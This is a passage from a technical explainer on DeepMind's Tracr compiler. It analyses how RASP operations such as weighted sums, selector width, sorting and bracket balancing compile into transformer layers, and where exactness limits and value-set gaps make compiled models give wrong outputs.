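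The looser tolerance is well above the rounding errors at the default L. It would still catch most mistakes that matter, since using the wrong step of the function usually changes the result by much more than 0.5 per cent.

### Turning a number into a one-hot vector

Selectors accept only categorical keys and queries, so a number cannot affect where a head attends until an MLP has converted it. Tracr does this with the same hidden layer. Only W₂ changes: instead of adding the difference between two numbers at each threshold, it adds the difference between two one-hot vectors. Writing e(y) for the one-hot vector of the value y, the output is

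```
output = e(f(v₁)) + Σₖ stepₖ(x) · (e(f(vₖ₊₁)) − e(f(vₖ)))
```

One unit test uses this version to calculate 1/x for 1, 2 and 3, with the results 1, 1/2 and 1/3 as categories. For an input of 2, the sum develops like this:

| | Entry for 1 | Entry for 1/2 | Entry for 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the threshold at 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold at 2.5, not passed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

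Each threshold moves the 1 from one category to the next. If the input is on a ramp, only part of the 1 moves. At an input of 1.495, the entries for 1 and 1/2 are both 0.5, and later layers receive the same kind of mixture that results from averaging one-hot vectors. Breaking the separation condition can therefore produce a vector that may not represent any value, rather than the slightly or badly wrong number it produces in the numerical version.

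To use a number unchanged in a selector, a programmer can apply the identity function and annotate the result as categorical. The categorical variable needs one dimension for each possible value.

### Weighted sums

Functions of two numbers are harder, because the buckets would have to be rectangles instead of intervals. Tracr compiles only one such function, the weighted sum ax + by, which it calls `LinearSequenceMap`. Both inputs and the output must be numerical.

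A weighted sum needs no thresholds. The only obstacle is the ReLU, and the layer can get round it by handling positive and negative parts separately:

```
z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)
```

The right-hand side is 3 − 0 when z is 3, and 0 − 3 when z is −3. An MLP can therefore compute ax + by with two hidden units, or with four if it splits x and y before weighting them. The tests check only the result, which is the same for both designs. They include negative weights and results. For example, with weights of −2 and −0.5, the inputs 4 and 1 give −8.5. The two inputs can also be the same variable, in which case weights of 1 and 2 turn 1 into 3.

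The result is exact apart from ordinary rounding. It doesn't depend on L or on the distance between possible values, and the layer works equally well for inputs the compiler didn't list. Tracr still infers a value set for the sum, because a later discretising MLP may need one to place its thresholds.

### Checking balanced parentheses

A string of parentheses is balanced if every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it. There are two conditions: reading from the left, closing brackets must never outnumber opening ones, and the totals must be equal at the end. Lindner and colleagues compile a program that checks both. For one type of bracket, it comes down to this:

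```
balance   = frac_prevs("(") - frac_prevs(")")
has_neg   = aggregate(select_all, balance < 0)
last_zero = aggregate(select_last, balance == 0)
balanced  = last_zero and not has_neg
```

The first line is `pair_balance`, which can use fractions instead of counts because dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the sign. The string "())(" shows why it needs both tests:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
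|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of opening brackets | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Fraction of closing brackets | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| `balance` | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| `balance < 0` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `balance == 0` | false | true | false | true |

The final balance is 0, so `last_zero` is true. But the balance was negative at the third bracket, so `has_neg`, the mean of the fourth row, is 1/4 instead of 0, and the program correctly returns false.

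The program switches between the two formats several times, depending on what each operation needs:

| Operation | From | To | How Tracr computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark opening and closing brackets | categorical | numerical | lookup table in an MLP |
| Fractions so far | numerical | numerical | two averaging heads |
| `balance` | numerical | numerical | `LinearSequenceMap` with weights 1 and −1 |
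| `balance < 0` | numerical | numerical | discretising MLP |
| `has_neg` | numerical | numerical | averaging head |
| `balance == 0` | numerical | categorical | discretising MLP |
| `last_zero` | categorical | categorical | head that copies from the last position |
| `not has_neg` | numerical | categorical | discretising MLP |
| `balanced` | categorical | categorical | lookup table of pairs |

The test for negative balances has to output a number because the next head averages it, while the test for zero can output a category because the next head only copies it. The final `and` is a non-linear function of two variables, so both of its inputs must be categorical.

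Much of this work happens in parallel. The two brackets need separate markers and separate heads, but Lindner and colleagues point out that the compiled `pair_balance` model has no more layers than `frac_prevs`. Its last MLP layer, unused in `frac_prevs`, computes the difference.

The full program handles several types of bracket by calculating a balance for each type and combining the tests with `or` and `and`. Lindner and colleagues call it dyck-n, after the Dyck languages of properly nested brackets, but because it checks each type separately, it also accepts "({)}", in which both types are balanced but the pairs overlap.

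#### The values around zero

The discretising MLPs in this program use a list of possible balances that poorly matches the balances that occur. For an average of 0s and 1s over at most n tokens, Tracr lists 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n. It then subtracts every value from every other. When n is 5, this gives 27 possible balances.

Some of the 27 listed values never occur, such as 1/20, the difference between 1/4 and 1/5. The list also omits some values that do occur, such as 3/5, the final balance of the string "(((()". These omissions cause no errors here because the program only checks whether the balance is negative, zero or positive, and the nearest listed value to 3/5 is also positive.

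The extra values are a bigger problem because they require more hidden units and narrow the buckets. 27 values have 26 thresholds, so each test of the balance uses 52 units for its steps, although two thresholds would be enough to identify zero. The listed values nearest to zero are 1/(n(n − 1)) above and below it, so the thresholds on either side of zero are at half that distance.

By the separation condition, this distance must be at least 1/L. With L at 100, it is 1/84 for a maximum length of 7, which is enough, and 1/112 for a maximum length of 8, which is not. From then on, a balance of exactly 0 is on the ramp of the threshold above it. In the one-hot result of `balance == 0`, the entry for "true" drops to 50/(n(n − 1)), and the rest of the 1 moves to "false":

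| Maximum length | Entry for "true" | Entry for "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The output layer takes the larger entry, so the program still gives the right answer up to a maximum length of 10. By this calculation, a model compiled for 11 or more tokens at the default exactness rejects every balanced string, including "()", because the thresholds depend on the maximum length, not the length of the input. Neither of the compiler's validation checks tests the distance between values, so no error appears.

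The test for negative balances is much more robust. Its output changes at only one threshold, just below zero, and the ramp extends downwards from there. Zero lies above the ramp, and the actual negative balances are never closer to zero than −1/n. At the default L, this test stays exact up to a maximum length of 99.

A programmer can fix the test for zero by raising `mlp_exactness` to at least 2n(n − 1), where n is the maximum length. This minimum is 220 for a length of 11 and 760 for a length of 20. Both values are above the documented range, but the balances lie between −1 and 1, so the hidden units stay small enough for 32-bit arithmetic.

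## Counting selected positions with selector width

Many RASP programs use the selector width, which is the number of positions a selector picks. A program that counts how often each letter occurs outputs this width directly, while a sorting program uses it as an intermediate step, counting the smaller numbers to find each number's place.

An attention head can't count the selected positions by averaging over them. For example, the average of the `one` dimension is 1 whether the selector picks two positions or twenty. Tracr solves this by including the BOS token in every count and measuring the share of attention that BOS gets.

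### The BOS token's share of attention

A counting head gives the BOS token a score of 100, the same as a selected position, whereas an averaging head gives it 50. If the selector picks w positions, 1 + w tokens tie for the highest score, and each gets an equal share of the attention.

The head reads only the `tokens:bos` dimension, which holds 1 at the BOS token and 0 everywhere else. Its output is therefore the BOS token's own share. Lindner and colleagues give the two steps of the calculation:

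```
attention head:  x = 1 / (1 + w)
MLP:             w = 1/x - 1
```

The program `make_count` in DeepMind's `lib.py` counts a given token, using a selector that picks every position where the token occurs. In a causal model, each position can see only itself and earlier positions, so the program gives a running count. For the letter "x" in "xacx", the model computes:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
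| Positions selected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of attention on the BOS token | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Count after the MLP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Unlike `frac_prevs`, which gives 1/2 at both the "a" and the final "x", this program distinguishes the two.

An empty selector needs no special treatment. The BOS token then gets all the attention, x is 1, and the count is 0.

In a counting head, the BOS score must equal the scores of the selected positions. If the selector picks one position, a BOS score of 99 would reduce the BOS token's share of attention from 1/2 to 0.27. The nearest reciprocal in the MLP's list is 1/4, so the model would output a count of 3 instead of 1.

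With the correct score, the head's only error is to place about e⁻¹⁰⁰ of its attention on each unselected position, far less than the e⁻⁵⁰ that an averaging head places on the BOS token. Any noticeable error in a count comes from the MLP.

### Counting without a BOS token

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed that a RASP program can count without a BOS token by using the first position of the input instead. Their construction amounts to this, where `sel` is the selector to be counted and `first` is a selector that always picks index 0:

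```
light  = 1 at index 0, 0 elsewhere
either = aggregate(sel or first, light)
both   = aggregate(sel and first, light)
width  = 1/either - 1 + both
```

The combined selector `sel or first` always includes index 0, so `either` is one divided by the number of positions the combined selector picks. Taking the reciprocal and subtracting 1 gives the number of selected positions other than index 0. The last term adds 1 if `sel` itself picks index 0.

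The correction is needed because index 0 holds an ordinary token, which the selector may or may not pick. A RASP selector never picks the BOS token, so Tracr can always subtract 1.

Tracr's version also needs one attention head instead of two, and it avoids combining selectors with `or` and `and`, which the compiler doesn't support in general. Lindner and colleagues therefore made selector width a basic operation of their compiler. A programmer couldn't write this version in RASP because a RASP program can't refer to the BOS token.

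### How the compiler builds the block

In the Tracr repository, `selector_width.py` builds the attention head and the MLP together. The head writes 1/(1 + w) into an auxiliary dimension, whose name ends in `selector_width_attn_output` and which doesn't correspond to any variable in the program. The MLP reads this dimension and writes the count elsewhere, but it leaves the reciprocal in place at every position except the BOS token's, so the residual stream then contains the same information in both forms.

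The MLP is a discretising MLP, so it needs a list of possible inputs. For every selector, Tracr uses all whole numbers from 0 to the maximum input length as the possible widths, though some may never occur. For example, in `hist`, which counts how often each token appears, every position selects at least itself, so the width is never 0.

The code turns each width v in the list into the reciprocal 1/(v + 1). For a maximum length of 5, the thresholds between these reciprocals are at 0.183, 0.225, 0.292, 0.417 and 0.75:

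| Width | Head's output | Thresholds passed | MLP's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 0 | 5 |

Larger counts have smaller reciprocals, so the MLP's output decreases in steps as its input increases. The MLP starts at the maximum count of 5 and subtracts 1 for each threshold the input passes.

The code calculates the list of results as `round((1 / x) - 1)`. The rounding removes small floating-point errors. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 1/(1/49) − 1 is 48.00000000000001. Such an error hardly matters in a numerical variable, but a one-hot variable has a dimension for 48 and none for 48.00000000000001. Tracr runs the function only while calculating the weights, so the rounding can't correct errors when the finished model runs.

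Like any other s-op, a width is categorical unless the programmer annotates it as numerical.

### Sorting with counts

Lindner and colleagues use a program called `sort_unique` to show how a count can become a position. In DeepMind's `lib.py`, the program sorts one variable by another. When it sorts the tokens by their own values, it comes down to this:

```
less_than  = select(tokens, tokens, <)
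target_pos = selector_width(less_than)
placement  = select(target_pos, indices, ==)
result     = aggregate(placement, tokens)
```

The first two lines count how many tokens are smaller than each token. If three are smaller, the token belongs at index 3. The last two lines make each index read from the token that belongs there. For the input [2, 4, 3, 1]:

| | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
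| Counting head's output | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| `target_pos` | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Index 0 therefore reads the 1, index 1 reads the 2, and so on, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4].

The compiled model has two pairs of layers. The first pair computes `target_pos`. In the second, an attention head moves the tokens and the MLP does nothing.

The first line of the paper's listing uses `<=`, although the text describes counting smaller elements. With `<=`, each token would also count itself, so every target position would be one too high. The first output position would be empty, and the largest number's target would be past the end of the sequence.

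The program requires distinct numbers because equal numbers get the same target position. In [2, 4, 2, 1], both 2s get index 1, so no number goes to index 2. The more general `sort` program breaks ties by adding a small multiple of the position to each number. If the smallest number is 1 and the maximum length is 5, it adds 0.2 times the position, which makes the sorting keys 2, 4.2, 2.4 and 1.6. The 2s now have different keys, so the program returns [1, 2, 2, 4].

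This requires an extra MLP layer and makes the one-hot keys much larger. With four numbers in the vocabulary and five positions, the keys have 20 possible values instead of four.

### Cleaning the BOS position

The counting block also runs at the BOS position, where it produces values that other parts of the model aren't designed to handle. The BOS token attends only to itself, so the head writes 1 into the auxiliary dimension. The MLP converts this to a count of 0, as it would for an empty selector. A count of 0 leaves the output dimension at 0 in the numerical format, but in the one-hot format it puts a 1 in the dimension for 0.

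If this 1 were left in place, `sort_unique` would lose its smallest number. At index 0, the head should attend to the token with a `target_pos` of 0, which scores 100. The BOS token would also match, raising its score from the usual 50 to 150. It would then take nearly all the attention, and the head would write its default instead of the smallest number.

Tracr removes the unwanted values with one extra hidden unit, which is 1 at the BOS token and 0 elsewhere. This unit subtracts 1 from the auxiliary dimension and, in the one-hot version, also from the dimension for a count of 0. It is in the same MLP layer as the conversion, so it doesn't make the model deeper.

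### How large counts go wrong

The reciprocals get closer together as the counts grow. For neighbouring widths w and w + 1, the gap between them is

```
1/(w + 1) - 1/(w + 2) = 1/((w + 1)(w + 2))
```

At the default exactness of L = 100, the discretising MLP needs a gap of at least 0.02 between input values. The values for widths 5 and 6 are 1/42 apart, or about 0.024, which is enough. The values for widths 6 and 7 are 1/56 apart, or about 0.018, so 7 is the first width whose value lands on a ramp.

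The figures that follow are derived from the reconstructed MLP formula and have not come from running compiled models. If only one ramp affects the result, which at the default L is true for widths from 7 to 12, the numerical output is

```
output = w - 1 + L/(2w(w + 1))
```

For a true width of 7, this gives 6 + 50/56, or 6.89. The one-hot version splits its 1 in the same proportions, with 0.89 in the dimension for 7 and 0.11 in the dimension for 6. From a width of 13, the input is on several ramps at once, and the one-hot vector spreads over three or more counts:

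| True width | Numerical output | One-hot entry for the true width | Count with the largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6.89 | 0.89 | 7 |
| 8 | 7.69 | 0.69 | 8 |
| 9 | 8.56 | 0.56 | 9 |
| 10 | 9.45 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 12 | 11.32 | 0.32 | 11 |
| 15 | 13.86 | 0.21 | 14 |
| 20 | 18.09 | 0.12 | 17 |

A numerical count is therefore wrong from 7 onwards, while a decoded one-hot count is right up to 9.

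The errors are always underestimates because each ramp lies just below its threshold. The MLP's output equals the average height of the staircase over a window of width 1/L that starts at the input and extends upwards, towards the reciprocals of smaller counts. For large widths, this average is close to L·ln(1 + (w + 1)/L) − 1. A true width of 50 would come out as about 40, and a width of 100 as about 69.

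Whether the count is exact depends only on the true width, unlike in the test for balanced parentheses, where the maximum length matters. In a counting block, a longer maximum length adds thresholds for larger counts without moving the existing ones, so a model compiled for 100 tokens still computes widths up to 6 exactly.

#### Effects on reversing and sorting

The consequences depend on how a program uses the count. Tracr's program for reversing a string subtracts each index from the length to find the position it should read from. For a string of ten letters, the one-hot length has an entry of 0.45 for 10 and 0.55 for 9, so the head gives the right position a score of 45 and the position before it a score of 55. By this calculation, the model turns "abcdefghij" into "ihgfedcbaa", dropping the "j" and repeating the "a".

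Sorting is slightly more robust. With 11 distinct numbers, the largest has a `target_pos` of 10, and its entry for 10 is only 0.45. At the last index it scores 45, below the BOS token's 50, so it gets only about 1 per cent of the attention. That is still enough to determine the answer, because the BOS token contributes nothing to the output.

With 12 numbers, the sort selects the wrong number for index 10. The largest number belongs at index 11, but most of its one-hot vector is in the dimension for 10. It scores 62 at index 10, while the correct number scores 45. Sorting the numbers 1 to 12 will therefore probably give 1 to 10 in order, followed by 12 twice.

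### Tests and a bug report

The repository's unit tests run the counting block on sequences of one, three and five tokens, with selectors that pick everything or nothing. They check numerical and one-hot outputs, with and without causal attention. The largest width they check is 5, below the point where the errors begin.

Another test, `test_selector_width_works_for_long_sequences`, builds the block for sequences of 20 and 50 tokens but never runs it on an input. It is meant to catch mismatches between the calculated counts and the list of permitted counts, such as 48.00000000000001 instead of 48. It would pass even if the finished block counted 20 tokens as 18.09.

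A user's report gives some independent support for the derivation. In *RASP validator fails for some programs*, langosco (2023) listed several programs whose compiled models gave wrong outputs. A commenter suspected that an approximation error in the selector-width MLP caused one of the failures and suggested raising the exactness. langosco confirmed that this program failed at the default exactness of 100 and worked at 120.

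An error of this kind should appear in that range. A count of 7 becomes exact once L reaches 112, and a one-hot count of 10 decodes correctly once L exceeds 110. The discussion doesn't include the width involved, so it supports the explanation but doesn't confirm exactly where counts fail.

### Choosing a larger exactness parameter

To count widths up to w exactly, a programmer needs an L of at least 2w(w + 1). If the program outputs the count directly and only the decoded one-hot count matters, any L above w(w + 1) is enough.

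| Largest count | L for exact counts | L for correct decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84 | above 42 |
| 7 | 112 | above 56 |
| 10 | 220 | above 110 |
| 20 | 840 | above 420 |
| 50 | 5,100 | above 2,550 |
| 100 | 20,200 | above 10,100 |

No value in the documented range of 1 to 100 gives exact counts above 6. The default is unlikely to change because, according to a notice on the page for langosco's report, the owner archived the repository on 10 April 2025.

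Centring each ramp on its threshold, instead of ending it there, would help a little. The values on both sides would have equal room, and the same L of 100 would give exact counts up to 9. The required L would still grow with the square of the count.

Very large values of L bring back the rounding errors that affect every discretising MLP. Here the errors are worst for small counts, which have the largest reciprocals and therefore produce the largest hidden values. With L at 20,200, an empty selector produces hidden values of up to about 20,000. At that size, neighbouring 32-bit floats are about 0.002 apart, so each step can be wrong by roughly that amount. An error of this size is too small to change a decoded one-hot count, but a numerical count sums the errors from up to 100 steps.

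## Programs that Tracr rejects or compiles wrongly

Raising the exactness parameter corrects large counts, but other programs fail whatever its value. Tracr rejects some of them with an error message. It accepts others that its building blocks cannot compute, though an optional check on a sample input may reveal the problem. Some programs pass every check and still give wrong outputs. Lindner and colleagues warn in the compile function's documentation that a few unsupported features "can cause silent errors".

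### Errors at compile time

Before building anything, Tracr checks each operation in the program against the rules in `validating.py`. If it finds violations, it stops and lists them. The step that infers value sets, in `basis_inference.py`, then enforces one more rule. Each program below breaks one rule. In these programs, `prevs` selects the current and earlier positions, `count` is a selector width annotated as numerical, and `frac_a` and `frac_b` are the fractions of tokens so far that are "a" and "b".

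| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| `select(count, indices, ==)` | Keys and queries must be categorical |
| `aggregate(prevs, tokens)`, annotated as numerical | An aggregate must have the same format as its input |
| `aggregate(prevs, is_x, default=1)` | A numerical default must be 0 |
| `frac_a * frac_b` | A function of two numbers must be a weighted sum |
| `aggregate(prevs, count)` | A numerical aggregate can average only 0s and 1s |

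Numerical keys fail because an attention head cannot select one particular value of a numerical variable, so the programmer has to convert the variable to a one-hot vector first.

An aggregate's input and output formats must match because Tracr builds W_OV to copy each input dimension to one output dimension. `tokens` has a dimension for every letter, while a numerical output has only one, so the programmer has to add a conversion before the aggregate. The error message is confusing because it labels the aggregate's own format as the input and the input's format as the output.

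A numerical default other than 0 would also appear at the BOS position, where later heads could read it by mistake. A programmer can get the same effect by detecting empty selections separately:

```
empty  = (selector_width(earlier) == 0)
result = 1·aggregate(earlier, is_x) - 1·empty
```

Here `earlier` selects strictly earlier positions, `empty` is numerical, and the second line is a `LinearSequenceMap`. For the input "axc", the result is −1, 0, 1/2, where −1 marks the position with nothing to average.

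Categorical aggregates accept only `None` as their default. When the default applies, the head writes nothing, so the variable's dimensions are all 0 and the output layer has no single largest entry to select. The value it returns is meaningless, and the repository's integration tests skip these positions when they compare categorical outputs.

Tracr rejects the product of two fractions because it has no block for non-linear functions of two numbers. It checks the type of operation rather than the function being computed, so writing x + y as a general `SequenceMap` of two numbers gives the same error. The sum has to be written as a `LinearSequenceMap`.

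The last rule in the table exists because Tracr cannot yet list the possible averages of numbers other than 0 and 1. According to a comment in the code, the current method fails for arbitrary values, but most examples average only binary ones. A correct list would be finite and often short. For example, whole numbers from 0 to 4, averaged over at most five positions, have 41 possible means.

Tracr also disallows boolean combinations of selectors, which a single attention head cannot represent in general. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing such a combination with one selector that compares pairs of values.

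A few other mistakes stop compilation too:

- The program never uses `tokens`, as in a program that only doubles `indices`.
- The vocabulary contains the name that the compiler uses for its BOS or padding token.
- A categorical function of two variables receives the same variable twice. The error message recommends a function of one variable instead.

A program can pass the check in `validating.py` and still break its rules. The check tracks operations by name, so if two operations share a name, it can skip one of them.

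### The cost of a lookup table for two variables

A programmer who needs a product can convert both numbers to one-hot vectors and use a categorical `SequenceMap`. Tracr compiles this to an MLP with one hidden unit for every pair of values:

```
hidden(i, j) = ReLU(x_i + y_j - 1)
```

Here x_i is 1 if the first variable has the value i, and y_j is 1 if the second has the value j. If the inputs are 3 and 5, the unit for that pair has the value 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Units that match only one input have the value 0, and the ReLU raises the rest from −1 to 0. The second matrix maps each unit to the output for its pair, so the layer can compute any function of the two variables.

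The number of units is the product of the sizes of the two value sets. A count over at most 20 positions has 21 possible values, so a function of two such counts needs 21 × 21 = 441 hidden units:

| Maximum length | Values per count | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 | 11 | 121 |
| 20 | 21 | 441 |
| 50 | 51 | 2,601 |
| 100 | 101 | 10,201 |

The output also needs many dimensions, because two numbers from 0 to 20 have 153 different products and a one-hot result needs a dimension for each. A function of three variables has to combine two of them first, so for the product of three such numbers, the second table would need 153 × 21 = 3,213 units. ALTA, a later compiler, can avoid much of this growth with sparse rules.

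The table also needs inputs that are exactly one-hot. At the default exactness, a count of 10 is encoded as 0.45 for 10 and 0.55 for 9. If both inputs are counts of 10, the unit for the pair (9, 9) holds 0.55 + 0.55 − 1, or about 0.1, and every other unit holds 0. By this calculation, the model decodes 10 × 10 as 81.

For whole numbers, an algebraic identity gives a cheaper product that keeps both inputs numerical:

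```
x·y = ¼(x + y)² - ¼(x - y)²
```

Tracr can compute the sum and the difference with `LinearSequenceMap`, square each with a discretising MLP, and combine the squares with another `LinearSequenceMap`. For numbers from 0 to 20, the sum and the difference have 41 possible values each, so each squaring MLP needs 81 hidden units, or 162 in total, plus a few for the weighted sums. For numbers up to 100, the squares need 802 units instead of the table's 10,201. The drawback is a deeper model, because the three steps must run in sequence. The method is also unsuitable for fractions, because Tracr's lists of possible fractions are incomplete.

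### The mean of a list of numbers

Taking the mean of a list looks like an ideal task for attention, which computes averages anyway. In RASP it takes two lines:

```
everything = select(tokens, tokens, true)
mean       = aggregate(everything, tokens)
```

Tracr compiles this program without an error, but the compiled model doesn't compute the mean. Both `tokens` and `mean` are categorical by default, so the head averages one-hot vectors. For the input [2, 2, 3, 5], it writes 1/2 in the dimension for 2 and 1/4 in each of the dimensions for 3 and 5. The output layer picks the largest entry, so the model returns the most common number in the list, 2, instead of the mean, 3.

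For the input [1, 2, 3, 4], the correct answer is 2.5, but the output has no dimension for that value because Tracr gives a categorical aggregate the same value set as its input. The output's entries for 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all 1/4, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

#### The check on a sample input

The compiler cannot easily detect this problem in advance, because a categorical aggregate works when it only moves values. Whether it has to average depends on how many positions the selector picks and which values they hold. Lindner and colleagues provide a separate function, `validate`, that runs a program in Python on a sample input and reports any categorical aggregate whose output contains a value missing from its input. The compile function doesn't call `validate`, so programmers have to run it themselves.

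The repository's tests confirm that the check reports a problem for the mean of [1, 2, 3, 4]. But its rule has a gap, because a mean can equal one of the numbers in the list:

| Input | Correct mean | Compiled model's output | Does the check report a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | a tie between 1, 2, 3 and 4 | yes |
| [1, 4, 4] | 3 | 4 | yes |
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | a tie between 1, 2 and 3 | no |
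| [2, 2, 3, 5] | 3 | 2 | no |
| [3, 3, 3] | 3 | 3 | no |

The last row is harmless because averaging identical one-hot vectors gives the same vector. The two rows above it show wrong answers that the check does not catch. A programmer who tests only [1, 2, 3] might think the program is safe, so several irregular inputs make a better test.

The check also runs every program as if each position could attend to the whole input, so it can report problems that a causal model wouldn't have.

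#### The numerical version

The README by Lindner and colleagues describes the numerical format as necessary for aggregates that take a mean. The obvious repair is therefore to convert the tokens to numbers first:

```
values = identity(tokens)
mean   = aggregate(everything, values)
```

When both lines are annotated as numerical, this program for the mean of a list passes every rule in `validating.py` but then fails in `basis_inference.py`, because its values are not all 0 or 1. It also fails in the categorical format, for a different reason.

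Both failures come from Tracr rather than from a limit of transformers. An attention head can average any numbers, even if they aren't in numerical form. If W_OV held the entries 1, 2, 3 and 4, a head could read the one-hot tokens and write their mean in a single step, but Tracr has no block that builds such a matrix.

#### Averaging one indicator per value

Tracr does support averages of 0s and 1s, and these are enough to build the mean. The program computes the fraction of positions that hold each number, multiplies each fraction by its number, and adds the results. For the numbers 1 to 4:

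```
f1   = aggregate(everything, tokens == 1)
f2   = aggregate(everything, tokens == 2)
f3   = aggregate(everything, tokens == 3)
f4   = aggregate(everything, tokens == 4)
low  = 1·f1 + 2·f2
high = 3·f3 + 4·f4
mean = 1·low + 1·high
```

All the variables are numerical, and the last three lines are `LinearSequenceMap` operations. For [1, 2, 3, 4], each fraction is 1/4, so `low` is 0.75, `high` is 1.75, and the mean is 2.5. No step uses a discretising MLP, so the result is exact apart from rounding.

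With k possible numbers, this takes k indicators, k attention heads and k − 1 sums, for a total of 3k − 1 dimensions. The four-number version needs 11. The heads run in parallel, so they make the model wider without adding layers.

Compilation time is a bigger obstacle, because Tracr builds the value set of every sum from all pairs of its inputs' values. With a maximum length of 20, each fraction has 21 listed values, so the sum of ten fractions could have up to 21¹⁰ values, or about 17 trillion. Many combinations give the same sum, but the list can still become too long to compute.

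Binary digits reduce the number of terms. The program can average one indicator for each digit instead of one for each number:

```
mean = 1·(average of the ones digit)
     + 2·(average of the twos digit)
     + 4·(average of the fours digit)
```

For [1, 2, 3, 4], the three averages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and the weighted sum is again 2.5. Numbers up to 10 need four digits, which limits the list to 21⁴ (194,481) values at a maximum length of 20.

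### Fractions missing from the value set

The wrong outputs in the rest of this section are predictions from the source code and the reconstructed MLP formula, not results from running compiled models.

For a numerical aggregate, `basis_inference.py` divides each possible input value by each possible number of selected positions. With inputs of 0 and 1 and a maximum length of 3, this gives 0, 1, 1/2 and 1/3. It omits 2/3, the average when two of three selected positions hold a 1. The method is correct only if a selection never contains more than one 1.

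The omission matters when a program applies a function to the average. This program should give the fraction of tokens so far that are not "x":

```
frac   = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
others = 1 - frac
```

For the input "xxa" and a maximum length of 3, the model computes:

| | x | x | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| `frac` | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Correct value of `others` | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Model's value of `others` | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

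The attention head writes 2/3 correctly. The discretising MLP then treats it as 1/2, the nearest value in its list, and outputs 1 − 1/2 instead of the correct 1/3. The error doesn't depend on exactly where the thresholds lie, because the MLP's steps have only the heights 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, the results for the four listed values.

This contradicts the statement in Lindner and colleagues' paper that their heuristics "ensure we find a superset of the values an s-op will take". The rules for elementwise functions do include every possible result if their inputs' lists are complete, but the rule for averages doesn't, so any function of an average is worked out from an incomplete list.

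The list becomes less complete as the maximum length grows. It has 11 of the 33 possible fractions at a length of 10, and 21 of 129 at a length of 20. It never contains a fraction between 1/2 and 1. The errors can therefore be large, as these results for `1 - frac` at a maximum length of 5 show:

| True fraction | Value the MLP uses | Correct output | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
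| 3/5 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 0 |

The fraction 3/4 lies on the threshold between 1/2 and 1, where the reconstructed ramp has just reached its full height. For 4/5, the model's output indicates that there are no other letters, although one token in five is different.

True/false tests can fail too. The condition `frac > 1/2` should be true when "x" makes up more than half of the input so far. But the MLP treats nearly every fraction between 1/2 and 3/4 as 1/2, so the model outputs "false" for "xxa", where the fraction is 2/3.

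The repository's unit test for this rule uses a maximum length of 2, where the possible averages are 0, 1/2 and 1, all of which are in the list. A test at length 3 would have exposed the problem. DeepMind's main examples also avoid it, because `frac_prevs` outputs the average directly and the balanced-parentheses program uses only the sign of a difference.

A correct list would contain every fraction from 0 to 1 whose denominator is at most the maximum length n. It would not require a larger exactness parameter, because the closest neighbours in the complete list are 1/(n(n − 1)) apart, as 1/(n − 1) and 1/n already are in the current list. The MLP would only need more hidden units. For a maximum length of 10, its steps would use 64 instead of 20.

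Without changing the compiler, a programmer can often avoid applying a function to the average:

- To get the fraction of other letters, the program can average `tokens != "x"` directly.
- For other straight-line functions, it can use `LinearSequenceMap`, which needs no list. To compute 1 − `frac`, it subtracts `frac` from a numerical s-op that is always 1.
- To test for a majority, it can subtract the fraction of "x" from the fraction of other letters and check whether the result is negative. Like the test for negative balances, this stays exact up to a maximum length of 99 at the default exactness.

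### Negative numbers that become zero

A program can lose negative numbers when it converts a categorical variable to a numerical one. Suppose the vocabulary is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the program uses the identity function to turn each token into a quantity:

| Token | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model's number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

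The MLP for this conversion applies the ReLU after its lookup table, so negative results become 0. Lindner and colleagues test the block only with functions whose results are zero or positive, so their tests don't reveal the error.

The discretising MLP doesn't have this problem. Neither do conversions to one-hot vectors, because they represent −1 by a 1 in the entry for that value, and the ReLU leaves the 1 unchanged.

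The value set still contains −2 and −1 because Tracr calculates it by running the function in Python. Later layers therefore have buckets for values they never receive. The optional check cannot detect the error because it runs only the RASP program, not the compiled model.

A programmer might mark opening brackets with 1 and closing brackets with −1, then average these values to get the balance. Tracr rejects this program with an error message, because a numerical aggregate cannot average −1. If a program instead outputs the negative number directly, adds it to another number, or applies another function to it, Tracr compiles the program wrongly without an error message.

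Negative values would still be lost if a program added 2 to every token, converted the results, and subtracted 2 with another elementwise function. Lindner and colleagues mention that Tracr combines consecutive elementwise operations into one. The combined function would again convert tokens directly to negative numbers, and the ReLU would remove them.

Splitting the number into its positive and negative parts avoids the problem:

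```
positive = max(tokens, 0)
negative = max(-tokens, 0)
signed   = 1·positive - 1·negative
```

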